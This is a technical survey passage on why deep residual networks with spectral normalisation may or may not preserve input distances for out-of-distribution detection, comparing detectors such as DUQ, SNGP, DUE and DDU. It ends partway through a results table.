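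Even a ratio of 1.2 would be exact, and therefore usable, in an infinitely wide network, but random variation can hide it in a finite one. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, sent pairs of inputs with known similarities through random networks and estimated how much information about the similarity survived. In tanh networks, the amount depended only on the ratio of width to depth, provided the map itself did not compress similarities too strongly. ReLU networks transmitted fewer bits than these tanh networks, by a factor of 1.3 to 4.6.

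### Ordered and chaotic networks

Poole and colleagues worked mainly with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. For tanh there is a choice of weight variance σ_w² and bias variance σ_b², and the behaviour of the network depends on the slope of the correlation map at c = 1:

$$\chi_1=\sigma_w^2\;\mathbb E\!\left[\phi'\!\left(\sqrt{q^*}\,Z\right)^2\right]$$

Here Z is a standard Gaussian variable and q* is the mean square that the values at a layer settle to. The slope is the factor by which one layer multiplies a small squared distance between two inputs.

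In the ordered regime, where χ₁ is below 1, nearby inputs move closer at every layer, and eventually every pair of inputs has a correlation of 1. In the chaotic regime, where χ₁ is above 1, nearby inputs move apart, and the correlation settles at some value below 1. The chaotic regime isn't good for OOD detection either, because the final correlation is the same whatever the initial one was, so two nearly identical photographs end up as far apart as a photograph and a house number. In simulations with 1,000 neurons per layer, correlations typically took about 20 layers to approach their final value.

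The approach is exponential in both regimes. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, showed that the remaining gap to the final correlation c* shrinks like

$$|c_\ell-c^*|\sim e^{-\ell/\xi}$$

where ℓ is the layer and, in the ordered regime, ξ = −1/ln χ₁. A slope of 0.9 gives a depth scale ξ of about 9.5 layers. They then trained tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ, or 57 layers in this example. By then the gap has fallen to about a quarter of a percent of its original size.

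On the boundary between the regimes, the "edge of chaos", χ₁ is 1 and ξ is infinite. Correlations still drift towards 1 there, but only polynomially. *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) proved that 1 − c falls like 1/ℓ for smooth activations such as tanh. The boundary is difficult to hit exactly in practice because its position depends on the width. According to Caesar, a tanh network of width 64 on the infinite-width boundary typically shrinks the squared distance between two nearby inputs by a factor of 14 over a hundred layers.

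### What a residual connection changes

A residual connection helps because part of each block's output is an unchanged copy of its input. If the residual branch contributes a share λ of the total variance, the map becomes

$$c'=(1-\lambda)\,c+\lambda\,J(c)$$

Any correlation that the plain map leaves unchanged is also unchanged here, so the correlation reaches the same final value in smaller steps. *Emergence of Globally Attracting Fixed Points in Deep Neural Networks* (Joudaki and Hofmann, 2024) derives this weighted average for activations in general.

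The effect is larger for tanh, as Yang and Schoenholz (2017) showed in *Mean Field Residual Networks*. The output of tanh is bounded, so each block adds roughly the same amount to a growing sum, and the share λ falls with depth. The steps therefore get smaller, which turns an exponential rate into a polynomial one without any fine-tuning of the weights. In the version without biases, correlations fall towards 0 roughly like ℓ^(−0.36). After 100 blocks that factor is still about 0.19, whereas an exponential with a depth scale of 10 layers would have reached 0.00005. The final correlation is also below 1, unlike in an ordered plain network.

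ReLU networks gain less, because with He initialisation the slope of J at c = 1 is exactly 1, so the plain network is already on the boundary. (Joudaki and Hofmann list ReLU among the activations that merge inputs exponentially fast, but the theorem they rely on needs a slope below 1.) Hayou and colleagues proved that in the plain network

$$1-c_\ell\sim\frac{9\pi^2}{2\ell^2}$$

and that residual connections change only the constant. In the equal-variance example the constant is four times larger, which is why the residual network takes twice as many layers to reach the same correlation.

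The equal-variance assumption is also unrealistic for very deep networks, because each block would double the mean square of the values, and 100 blocks would multiply it by about 10³⁰. Yang and Schoenholz report that the values in their random ReLU residual networks exceeded the range of computer arithmetic after about 100 layers. One remedy, which *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) describes for networks without normalisation, is to shrink the residual branch as the number of blocks L grows. If the branch has only 1/L of the variance of the skip connection, iterating the weighted map gives two inputs that start at right angles a correlation of about 0.25 at the last block, however large L is. So a deep residual network need not merge its inputs, and how far it does depends on the scale of the branches.

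### Batch normalisation

Real ResNets usually control this growth with batch normalisation, which subtracts each neuron's mean over the current batch of inputs and divides by its standard deviation. Batch normalisation considerably changes the correlations in random networks.

Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021), in *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, proved a theorem for networks without a nonlinear activation and with only the rescaling half of batch normalisation. They define an orthogonality gap V, which is zero when all the vectors in the batch have equal length and are at right angles. For a batch of n inputs and layers of width d, its expected value satisfies

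$$\mathbb E[V_{\ell+1}]\le 2\left(1-\tfrac23\alpha\right)^{\ell}+\frac{3n}{\alpha\sqrt d}$$

where α is a positive lower limit on how close the batch comes to being linearly dependent at any layer. The first term vanishes exponentially with depth. The second is a floor that falls with width, but it is very loose. For ten inputs and a width of 1,000 it is at least 3, although V can never exceed 1, so at that size the theorem guarantees nothing.

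The simulations in the same work are better evidence. At a width of only 32, two highly correlated inputs became nearly orthogonal in the batch-normalised network, while two orthogonal inputs became aligned in a plain one. An earlier paper, *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues, 2020), found the corresponding effect on rank in ReLU networks too. Without normalisation, a batch's vectors soon span very few directions, and batch normalisation prevents this.

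With ReLU the vectors don't become fully orthogonal. For a batch of B inputs, Yang, Pennington and colleagues derived the correlation to which every pair converges:

$$c^*=J\!\left(\frac{-1}{B-1}\right)\approx\frac1\pi$$

For a large batch this is an angle of about 71°. The formula can be explained by starting with a batch in which all pairs of inputs are equally correlated. Subtracting the batch average removes what the inputs have in common and leaves each pair with a correlation of −1/(B−1), which is close to 0. ReLU then raises it to about 0.318, as in the first row of the table, and the next layer's normalisation removes the common part again. In *Batch Normalization Decomposed*, Nachum, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) measured typical angles of about 75° after 30 layers, and about 60° when they left out the subtraction. When they kept the subtraction and ReLU but left out the rescaling,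 all inputs but one merged into a single cluster, and the remaining input moved far away at right angles to the cluster.

Batch normalisation therefore prevents the merging, but it does not preserve the original distances. With a large batch, each layer near the final state multiplies a pair's deviation from the common correlation by about 0.73, so less than 5% remains after ten layers. Similar and dissimilar pairs end up at nearly the same angle, much as in a chaotic network. Yang, Pennington and colleagues also proved that in a batch-normalised network without skip connections, the squared size of the gradients grows by a factor of about 1.47 per layer back towards the input. Over 50 layers, this is a factor of about 200 million, which makes very deep networks of this kind untrainable. These results don't describe a real ResNet, because its skip connections carry part of the input past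 each normalised branch.

The calculation also normalises with the statistics of the current batch. A deployed network usually uses averages stored during training, so an unfamiliar image doesn't affect the values used to normalise it.

### Once training starts

These results describe networks at initialisation, and training can move inputs apart again. Nachum and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks without batch normalisation, and these reached high training accuracy even though their vectors spanned few directions at the start. An earlier experiment that suggested such networks fail had used a default weight variance that was too small. Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach observed that when the vectors start out aligned, gradient descent spends many steps separating them before it makes progress on classification. Starting from orthogonal vectors avoided this delay, even without batch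 normalisation.

*Network Degeneracy as an Indicator of Training Performance* (2023) found that networks which nearly align their inputs at initialisation tend to perform worse after training. Caesar trained 96-layer tanh networks on MNIST, and only 10 of 100 with a standard initialisation reached 85% training accuracy within two passes through the data, compared with 91 of 100 when the initialisation took depth and width into account. Deep networks can also start well without skip connections. In *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022) changed the shape of the activation function instead, and their networks, which also had no normalisation, came close to ResNets in accuracy.

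Yang and Schoenholz could not predict the test accuracy of their residual networks from the angle between two inputs' feature vectors. For ReLU networks, the Euclidean distance between the vectors predicted accuracy much better. This distance grows with depth even as the angle shrinks, because the vectors get longer.

These experiments measured classification, so they show only that training can separate inputs when the labels require it. The labels never require this for OOD images. The theory also doesn't cover convolutions or the attention layers of language models. Guaranteeing that a trained residual network keeps different inputs apart requires a separate limit on how much each residual branch can stretch distances.

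## Residual connections with bounded weights: the distance guarantee and its limits

A residual block computes f(x) = x + g(x), so it can give two different inputs the same output only if its branch g exactly cancels the difference between them. If g always changes by less than its input does, this can't happen. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to build an OOD detector called SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process). SNGP limits the weights of a residual network so that its features preserve differences between inputs. It also replaces the final linear classifier with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty rises with distance from the training features.

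### The bound for one block and for twelve

Suppose g multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most a, with a below 1. For inputs x and y, the block's outputs differ by (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y)). The second term is at most a times as long as the first. In the worst case it points the opposite way and cancels a share a of the difference, and at the other extreme it points the same way and adds that share. Therefore

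$$(1-a)\,\lVert x-y\rVert\;\le\;\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert\;\le\;(1+a)\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

*Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) gives this proof. A function with such lower and upper bounds is called bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart (sensitivity), and the upper bound stops small input changes from having large effects (smoothness).

The lower bound comes entirely from the skip connection. Limiting the weights of a plain network gives only an upper bound, since a network whose weights are all zero satisfies any such limit and maps every input to the same point. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), which applies SNGP to microscope slides, therefore wrongly calls the weight limit "equivalent" to the bi-Lipschitz condition.

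With L blocks in a row, the factors multiply:

$$(1-a)^L\,\lVert x-y\rVert\;\le\;\lVert f_L\circ\dots\circ f_1(x)-f_L\circ\dots\circ f_1(y)\rVert\;\le\;(1+a)^L\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

Wide ResNet-28-10, the image network on which Liu and colleagues tested SNGP, has 12 residual blocks. If a = 0.5 in each, the network preserves at least 0.5¹², or about 0.00024, of any distance and stretches it by a factor of at most 1.5¹², or about 130. These two factors differ by a factor of 3¹² = 531,441, so the bound guarantees that one pair of images stays further apart than another only if the first pair starts out more than 531,441 times as far apart. But two different CIFAR-sized images with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255 are at least 1 apart and at most 255 × √3072, or about 14,100. The bound therefore ensures that different images are not mapped to the same point, but it cannot prove on its own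 that an image of a house number stays further from a photograph than two photographs stay from each other.

These are worst cases, and some would be harmless. For example, if every block had g(x) = −0.5x, all distances would shrink by the same factor, and a Mahalanobis score would cancel the shrinkage.

A smaller a makes the bound tighter. With a = 1/12, the 12 blocks keep at least 35% of the distance between any two inputs and stretch it by at most a factor of 2.6. But a smaller a also limits how much each block can change its input. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, the longer version of the SNGP paper, that too strict a limit pushes the network towards the identity function and hurts its accuracy on new data.

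### Spectral normalisation

The largest factor by which a weight matrix W can stretch a vector is its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so a layer that computes ReLU(Wx + b) can't stretch distances by more than the spectral norm of W. For a branch with several layers, multiplying the layers' limits gives a limit for the whole branch. The branches in Behrmann and colleagues' networks have three convolutions, so keeping the spectral norm of each at or below 0.9 gives a ≤ 0.9³ = 0.729.

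Computing all the singular values of every layer at every training step would be slow, so power iteration estimates only the largest one. It starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by the weight matrix W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round increases the share of v that lies along the direction W stretches most, so the length of Wv approaches the largest singular value from below. For example, if W multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, and v starts with two equal coordinates, the estimate is 2.24 at first, 2.98 after one round, and 2.9998 after two.

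Spectral normalisation then compares the estimate σ̂ with a chosen coefficient c and rescales the matrix if the estimate is too large:

$$W\leftarrow\begin{cases} c\,W/\hat\sigma & \text{if }\hat\sigma>c\\ W & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With c = 0.9, the example matrix would multiply the two coordinates by 0.9 and 0.3, so rescaling also shrinks the direction that was already within the limit of 1. Mukhoti and colleagues run only one round of power iteration per training step. This works because the weights change little between steps, so each round can start from the previous vector.

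A convolution is also a linear map, but its full matrix has a row for every output value and is far too large to handle. One shortcut reshapes the kernel into a small matrix and uses that matrix's largest singular value, but for kernels larger than one pixel this can be far from the convolution's true norm. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel of ones reshaped into a single row has a largest singular value of 3, whereas the convolution multiplies a uniform image by 9 away from the edges. Behrmann and colleagues instead ran the power iteration by applying the convolution and its transpose to image-shaped arrays. This converges to the true norm, but stopping early gives an underestimate, so the true norm can slightly exceed c. They therefore used a Fourier-based method after training to compute the exact singular values and confirm that every branch stayed below 1. In their setup, normalisation raised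 the time per training step from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds.

Weight normalisation, an older method by Salimans and Kingma, has a different purpose from spectral normalisation. It writes each neuron's weight vector as a length times a direction and trains the two separately, which can speed up learning. The length can take any value, so the method doesn't limit how far a layer stretches distances. Even with every length fixed at 1, a layer of 512 neurons that all had the same weight vector would stretch an input along that vector by √512, or about 22.6, because it would produce 512 equal outputs. The abstract of the 2020 SNGP paper uses the term "weight normalization" for its spectral normalisation step, as do Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*.

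### Gradient penalties and invertible networks

Another way to encourage both bounds is a two-sided gradient penalty, which an earlier detector called DUQ uses. It leaves the weights alone and adds a term to the loss:

$$\lambda\,\bigl(\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert-1\bigr)^2$$

The penalty term is zero when a small input step in the steepest direction changes the output by the length of that step. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say the term is easy to implement but is only a soft constraint, and that results depend heavily on its weight λ. They found spectral normalisation more stable.

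A more basic weakness is that the penalty measures only one length at each training input, while an image can change in thousands of directions. The feature extractor z = x₁ from the earlier two-dimensional example has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so it incurs no penalty, yet it still places the point (2, 50) at the centre of a class. Liu and colleagues raise a different objection for residual networks. In one dimension, a block x + g(x) has slope 1 + g′(x), and the easiest way to bring that slope to 1 is to make g flat, so the penalty can push the blocks towards leaving their inputs unchanged.

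Behrmann and colleagues built networks that satisfy the theory's conditions. Every residual branch has a Lipschitz constant below 1, and no layer reduces the number of values. Where an ordinary ResNet shrinks the image, theirs moves neighbouring pixels into separate channels, which loses no information. They also pad the input's three colour channels with zeros to make 16 channels.

Such a network has an inverse, which they compute block by block. Given the output y = x + g(x), they start with the guess x = y and repeatedly replace it with y − g(x). Each round multiplies the error by at most a, so with a = 0.5, ten rounds leave at most a thousandth of it. Networks with 54 blocks gave the following test errors:

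| Dataset | No limit | c = 0.9 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.69% | 6.78% | 6.93% | 8.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.97% | 24.58% | 25.99% | 29.45% |

A mild limit on the weights barely reduces performance, while a strict one reduces it clearly. A conventional ResNet of similar size reached 5.50% and 24.30%. Without any limit, the same procedure failed to reconstruct CIFAR images from their features but succeeded on MNIST, so training sometimes produces an invertible network without a constraint that enforces invertibility.

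The reconstructions also suggest that the worst-case bound is far too pessimistic. With c = 0.9 and three convolutions per branch, the bound guarantees only that 0.271⁵⁴, or about 2 × 10⁻³¹, of the distance between two inputs remains after 54 blocks. Because 32-bit arithmetic carries about seven digits, differences that had shrunk this much would have been lost to rounding. Yet 5 to 20 rounds per block recovered CIFAR-10 images with no visible error.

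A function can have an inverse without being bi-Lipschitz. The function x³ has an inverse, but it shrinks a distance of 0.01 from zero to 0.000001, and it shrinks smaller distances by an even larger factor. Behrmann and colleagues point out that, unlike their design, other invertible designs don't limit by construction both how much distances can shrink and how much they can grow. According to van Amersfoort and colleagues, reversible networks also need considerably more memory and can be difficult to train, and most detectors use a looser constraint.

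### Where practice leaves the theory

Mukhoti and colleagues used cross-validation to set the coefficient c to 3, and values between 3 and 6 are typical of this line of work. Each residual branch in Wide ResNet-28-10 has two convolutions, so a coefficient of 3 lets a go as high as 9. But once a reaches 1, the lower bound 1 − a is zero or negative and no longer guarantees any distance between outputs. For example, a branch with g(x) = −x would be allowed, and its block would output zero for every input.

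Liu and colleagues justify making the coefficient c adjustable by noting that dropout and batch normalisation also rescale the branch, so c isn't the limit on the branch as a whole. They are right, but the value of c then no longer comes from the theory. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial, lists the need to tune c carefully as an obstacle to adopting SNGP, because c trades accuracy against distance awareness.

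Batch normalisation usually counteracts the limit. After training, it multiplies channel i by γ_i/√Var_i, where γ_i is a learned scale and Var_i is the stored variance. A channel with a scale of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 becomes ten times larger. In trained ResNets, van Amersfoort and colleagues found factors of up to about 12, and 95% of channels had a factor above 1. Two convolutions at 3 and two batch normalisation layers at 12 could together stretch distances in a branch by a factor of up to 1,296. Their detector, DUE, also applies spectral normalisation to the batch normalisation layers. This gives the whole network a known upper bound, but it restores the lower bound only if the product of the layer bounds in each branch is below 1.

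Some skip connections also change their input. Where a ResNet halves the width and height of an image, its skip connection is usually a 1 × 1 convolution that moves two pixels at a time. It reads only the top-left pixel of each 2 × 2 patch, so the other three can reach the output only through the residual branch. Mukhoti and colleagues replaced this convolution with average pooling, which uses all four pixels but still loses information. For example, a patch with the values 1, −1, −1 and 1 has the same average as a patch of zeros. Mukhoti and colleagues also replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

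Preserving distances also helps only if the output layer responds to them. SNGP approximates its Gaussian process with a fixed number of random cosine functions (1,024 in the image experiments), so the approximation is a linear model with finitely many weights. With enough data, the uncertainty in all of these weights becomes negligible, and so does the model's uncertainty at every input. In a one-dimensional example by van Amersfoort and colleagues, SNGP's uncertainty in a gap in the training data was high with 1,000 training points. With a million points, it was as low in the gap as near the data. DUE uses a different approximation, which remained uncertain in the gap.

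### Fewer features than pixels

The larger problem is that, even with a perfectly enforced limit, the distance guarantee cannot hold for a network that outputs fewer values than it takes in. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, proved that no function from n dimensions to fewer than n can be bi-Lipschitz. Wide ResNet-28-10 reduces the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 640 features. The proof of the residual bound assumes that x and g(x) have the same number of values, a condition the 2020 SNGP paper left out.

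A bi-Lipschitz function is continuous, and its lower bound ensures that different inputs have different outputs. A theorem by Brouwer implies that any continuous function from a space to one of lower dimension sends some different inputs to the same output, so a bi-Lipschitz function cannot reduce dimension.

A second argument gives a way to find near-collisions. Close to any image, the network behaves like a linear map with 640 rows and 3,072 columns. At least 3,072 − 640 = 2,432 independent directions have no effect on the output of such a map, and these form its null space. A step of length ε along one of them changes the network's features by an amount of order ε². The null space turns slightly after each step, so we recompute it before the next one and choose directions that don't undo the earlier steps. With 100 steps of length 0.01, the image moves a distance of order 1 while the features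 change by an amount of order 0.01. With 10,000 steps of length 0.0001, the feature change falls to order 0.0001. By taking smaller steps, we can therefore move a long way through image space with almost no effect on the features.

The theorem shows only that some inputs collide, not that ordinary images do. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result about random projections, about 520 dimensions are enough to keep every squared distance among 50,000 points to within 50%, however many dimensions the points started with. Liu and colleagues similarly note that a network can approximately preserve distances after a large reduction in dimension. This is possible because natural images occupy only a small part of pixel space. But a trained network is not a random projection, and a map that preserves distances among the training images may still collapse directions in which those images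 don't vary. OOD inputs can differ from the training data in these directions.

The problem doesn't arise in this literature's toy examples. Liu and colleagues show that SNGP becomes uncertain away from two moon-shaped classes in the plane, but their network has 128 units per layer. It maps two dimensions to 128, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the figure provides little evidence about a map from 3,072 dimensions to 640.

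The 2022 version of the SNGP paper adds the equal-dimension condition, calls strict distance preservation "both impossible and likely undesirable", and aims for approximate preservation instead. Mukhoti and colleagues cite Smith and colleagues to support the claim that spectral normalisation leads to bi-Lipschitz networks, but the first theorem in that work states that the networks in use can't be bi-Lipschitz.

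### What dropping pixels removes

Smith and colleagues wanted to explain why the method seemed to work anyway. They observe that a downsampling layer is an ordinary operation followed by the deletion of pixels. For example, a convolution that moves two pixels at a time gives the same output as one that moves one pixel at a time, if we then delete every second row and column. Only the deletion has to lose information, and it loses fine detail. If a row of pixels alternates between 1 and −1, keeping every second pixel can leave only the 1s, so the row looks the same as one that was 1 throughout. Some networks blur the row first, which turns it into zeros. The detail is still lost, but the result can no longer be confused with a row of 1s. Patterns that are coarse enough for the new pixel spacing survive.

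Coarse differences between two images could therefore survive the whole network, provided that the blocks in between preserve them. Let H be a filter that removes all detail too fine for the last feature map. For a block whose branch has a below 1, Smith and colleagues argue that

$$\lVert H f(x)-H f(y)\rVert\;\ge\;(1-a)\,\lVert H x-H y\rVert$$

as long as low frequencies dominate the difference between the two inputs of each ReLU. This means that no other frequency band of the same width is stronger than the low band. Convolutions cause no difficulty, because they rescale each frequency separately. ReLU mixes frequencies, and the proof relies on the claim that mixing can only weaken a band that already dominates.

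That claim is false, as four pixels are enough to show. Let x = (2, 2, −2, 2) and y = (0, 0, −1, 0), and let the low band be just the average. The difference is (2, 2, −1, 2), which sums to 5, while its other frequency components all have size 3, so the low band dominates. After ReLU the difference is (2, 2, 0, 2), which sums to 6, so the low band has grown. Now take a block that computes x − (5/6)ReLU(x). Its branch has a = 5/6, which satisfies the condition, but both outputs have an average of −1/4. The block has erased the low-frequency difference completely. (The proof replaces the size of a sum of frequency terms with the sum of their sizes, which ignores cancellation.)

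The measurements are better evidence than the theorem. Smith and colleagues trained Wide ResNets and checked, for pairs of training images, whether each branch shrank the low-frequency distance, as their argument requires. With spectral normalisation coefficients below 1, every branch did so for every pair. With a coefficient of 3, the branch in the first block failed to shrink the distance for 31% of MNIST pairs and 2% of Fashion-MNIST (clothing image) pairs. On CIFAR-10, every branch shrank the distance for essentially every pair, both at every coefficient and without spectral normalisation.

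The CIFAR-10 result supports the idea that ResNets keep coarse differences between ordinary images. But networks without spectral normalisation keep them too, so this property can't explain any advantage of spectral normalisation on CIFAR-10. The stated condition can't fully explain the result, since low frequencies dominated only 66% of the CIFAR-10 images and as few as 17% of the feature maps in some blocks. Both images in each pair came from the same dataset, so the check doesn't show whether ResNets also keep the differences between a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number.

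The argument also guarantees less than it seems to, because a standard Wide ResNet ends by averaging each channel over all positions. This average is the channel's lowest-frequency component, so if the low band must also be preserved through this step, it contains only the channel averages.

### Searching for colliding images

Smith and colleagues also searched for collisions directly. Computing the null space at every step is slow for a large network, so their algorithm uses a cheaper rule. It draws a random direction, removes the part that would change the distance between the current features and the original ones, and takes a small step along what remains. They ran it on CIFAR-10 networks until the image had moved a distance of about 4.47:

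| Coefficient c | Feature distance, any change allowed | Feature distance, only low-frequency changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 0.67 | 0.48 |

A strict limit made collapse harder to produce, as the theory suggests. The features moved about a third further at c = 0.9 than without a limit, while the difference at c = 3, the value Mukhoti and colleagues chose, was only 12%. Networks can differ in the overall scale of their features, and the table doesn't correct for this, so these gaps may partly reflect scale.

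Under the frequency explanation, low-frequency changes should be the hardest to hide, but in the second column they moved the features less than other changes did. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the feature maps inside the network, where low frequencies need not dominate even if they do in the image. When they inserted a blurring filter after every block, low-frequency changes did move the features substantially, but the network lost a lot of accuracy. These images come from a deliberate search, much like the ones Jacobsen and colleagues constructed, so they provide little evidence about how often unrelated photographs have nearly the same features.

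### Penalising small singular values directly

If the skip connection is the only source of the lower bound, one alternative is to impose a lower bound on the weights themselves. Venkataramanan and Denzler (2025), in *Distance-informed Neural Processes*, do this for neural processes, models that predict the label of a new input by comparing it with a set of labelled examples. They add a penalty for every layer whose smallest singular value falls below λ₁ or whose largest exceeds λ₂:

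$$\mathcal L_{\text{bi-Lip}}=\sum_{l}\max(0,\lambda_1-\sigma^{l}_{\min})^2+\max(0,\sigma^{l}_{\max}-\lambda_2)^2$$

They also need an activation function that never becomes completely flat, such as leaky ReLU.

They tested the penalty with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, using features from a VGG-16 network, which has no skip connections. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for perfect detection, as AUROC is, but also depends on the proportion of OOD inputs. It was 87.9% without any constraint, 88.9% with a gradient penalty, 89.7% with a spectral penalty on the largest singular value alone, and 90.6% with both bounds. The lower bound appears to help a little, but about two thirds of the total gain came from the upper bound, which can't prevent collapse in layers without skip connections. Some of the benefit of these methods may therefore come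 from smoothness.

The theorem about dimensions also applies to this penalty. For a matrix that isn't square, Venkataramanan and Denzler compute the singular values from the smaller of WWᵀ and WᵀW, which leaves out the null space. The one-row matrix (1, 0) keeps the horizontal coordinate and discards the vertical one, but its smallest singular value by this calculation is 1, so it would meet the penalty's requirement with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1.

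Ataei and colleagues take a different approach that needs only an upper bound on the network, not a lower one. They estimate uncertainty from the distance between a new input and the nearest stored training input, together with an assumed limit on how fast the true function can change. They tested the method on regression and control problems, including some with gaps in the training data, but not on detecting unfamiliar images.

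### Is pixel distance the right distance?

All these methods try to preserve the distance between inputs, which for images is the distance between lists of pixel values. This can be a poor guide to whether two images are similar. Take a 32 × 32 grayscale image of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternating between 0 and 1. Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes all 1,024 pixels by 1, so the two images are √1024 = 32 apart. A plain grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is only 16 away from either one, so the striped image is closer to plain grey than to a shifted copy of itself. A network that preserved such distances would not obviously be a better detector, and van Amersfoort and colleagues call input distance "less meaningful" for data such as images. They give this as a reason to put a Gaussian process on learned features, but their constraint still ties distances between those features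 to distances between inputs.

Liu and colleagues reply that the distance in their theory need not be pixel distance. It can be any distance that suits the data, such as similarity in meaning for sentences. The upper bound would then keep the features from reacting to meaningless changes in the pixels, and the lower bound would keep them from ignoring meaningful ones. But this requires the bounds to apply to a meaningful distance, and spectral normalisation works with Euclidean distance. It limits the singular values of a layer's weight matrix, which control how much the layer can change the Euclidean distance between its inputs. In the first layer of an image network, those inputs are pixel values, and the method does not replace pixel distance with one based on meaning.

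A better reply, based on the frequency analysis, is that if networks mainly keep coarse differences, the distance they preserve is closer to the distance between blurred images. Blurring turns both striped images into the same grey, so the shift no longer matters. However, this distance still doesn't reliably track meaning, since a cat and a dog on the same lawn can look more alike after blurring than the same dog on grass and on snow. If networks preserve this distance, it should help more in detecting far-OOD images than near-OOD ones, which differ from in-distribution images mainly in meaning.

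One can also argue that the preserved distance doesn't have to be a good one, because the lower bound only needs to stop different inputs from merging. Within the two bounds, training can still stretch the differences that matter and shrink the rest. This argument is reasonable, but only for a loose constraint. With a = 0.5 and 12 blocks, the network can scale some directions half a million times more than others, which leaves plenty of room to learn a useful distance and almost as much to map an unfamiliar image close to familiar ones. Tightening the bounds removes some of that room, but it also ties the features more closely to pixel distance. Venkataramanan and Denzler list distance measures designed for the task as future work. For OOD detection, designing one would require some idea of how unfamiliar inputs will differ from familiar ones.

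## What experiments show about residual connections and spectral normalisation

DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU, four detectors that rely on the bi-Lipschitz argument, appeared in 2020 and 2021. Each constrains the feature extractor and adds its own way of measuring how far an input's features lie from the training features. A detector's good performance could come from the constraint, the distance measure, the residual network or better training, and early comparisons often changed several of these at once.

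### Four detectors

DUQ (2020) stores one centroid per class in feature space and replaces the softmax with a separate score for each class:

$$K_c(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_c(x)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here d_c is the distance from the image's features, after a learned linear transformation, to the centroid of class c. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score and treats an image as unfamiliar if that score is low. A two-sided gradient penalty discourages collapse. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that ambiguous images also get low scores. If two centroids are 4σ apart, a digit halfway between them scores only e⁻², or about 0.14, for both classes, so its scores are similar to those of an image far from every centroid. DUQ also treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and training did not converge when Mukhoti and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100.

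SNGP, from the same year, combines a spectrally normalised residual network with an approximate Gaussian process. The process gives each class score a value and a variance, which researchers have turned into an OOD score in different ways. Postels and colleagues describe an OOD score that is high when all the class scores are low. Mukhoti and colleagues instead sampled the class scores at random, averaged the resulting probabilities and used the entropy of the average.

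DUE (2021) also uses a spectrally normalised residual network, but its Gaussian process uses inducing points, a small set of artificial points in feature space that stand in for the training set. The computation for an exact Gaussian process on N training points grows as N³, while m inducing points reduce this to m²N. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, van Amersfoort and colleagues needed only ten inducing points, which cuts the count from about 10¹⁴ operations to 5 million. The whole model ran 3% slower than an ordinary classifier. An earlier method, GPDNN, first reduced the features to 25 numbers. DUE uses all 640 features of its Wide ResNet, because reducing them further would make collapse more likely.

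DDU (2021) has the simplest output stage. It trains an ordinary softmax classifier on a spectrally normalised residual network, then fits one Gaussian per class to the training features and uses the density as the OOD score. It still uses the softmax to recognise ambiguous images. Mukhoti and colleagues keep both parts because the Gaussian mixture that best predicts the labels may not be the one that best fits the features.

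They compared these detectors, except DUE, on a Wide ResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10. AUROC values from here on are in percent.

| Detector | Test accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, ordinary network | 95.98 | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 |
| DUQ | 94.6 | 93.71 | 85.92 | 86.83 |
| SNGP | 96.04 | 94.0 | 91.13 | 89.97 |
| DDU | 95.97 | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 |
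| Entropy of five networks' average | 96.59 | 97.73 | 92.13 | 90.06 |

In these figures, the two detectors from 2020, DUQ and SNGP, did not clearly beat the softmax entropy of an ordinary network. DUQ scored lower on all three OOD sets, and SNGP scored higher only on the two near sets. DDU scored about the same as an ensemble of five networks, which takes five times as much compute to run. However, the team that proposed DDU ran the comparison and used the settings from the original papers for DUQ and SNGP. DDU's advantage over softmax entropy also depended on the network. On SVHN it was 3.4 points with the Wide ResNet but only 1.0 with a ResNet-50.

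### DUE's comparison with VGG-19

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested the constraint on two existing ways of putting a Gaussian process on learned features, GPDNN and SV-DKL. They trained each method on CIFAR-10 with two feature extractors and used SVHN as the OOD set:

| Method | Wide ResNet with spectral normalisation | VGG-19 without it |
|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 95.9 | 49.8 |
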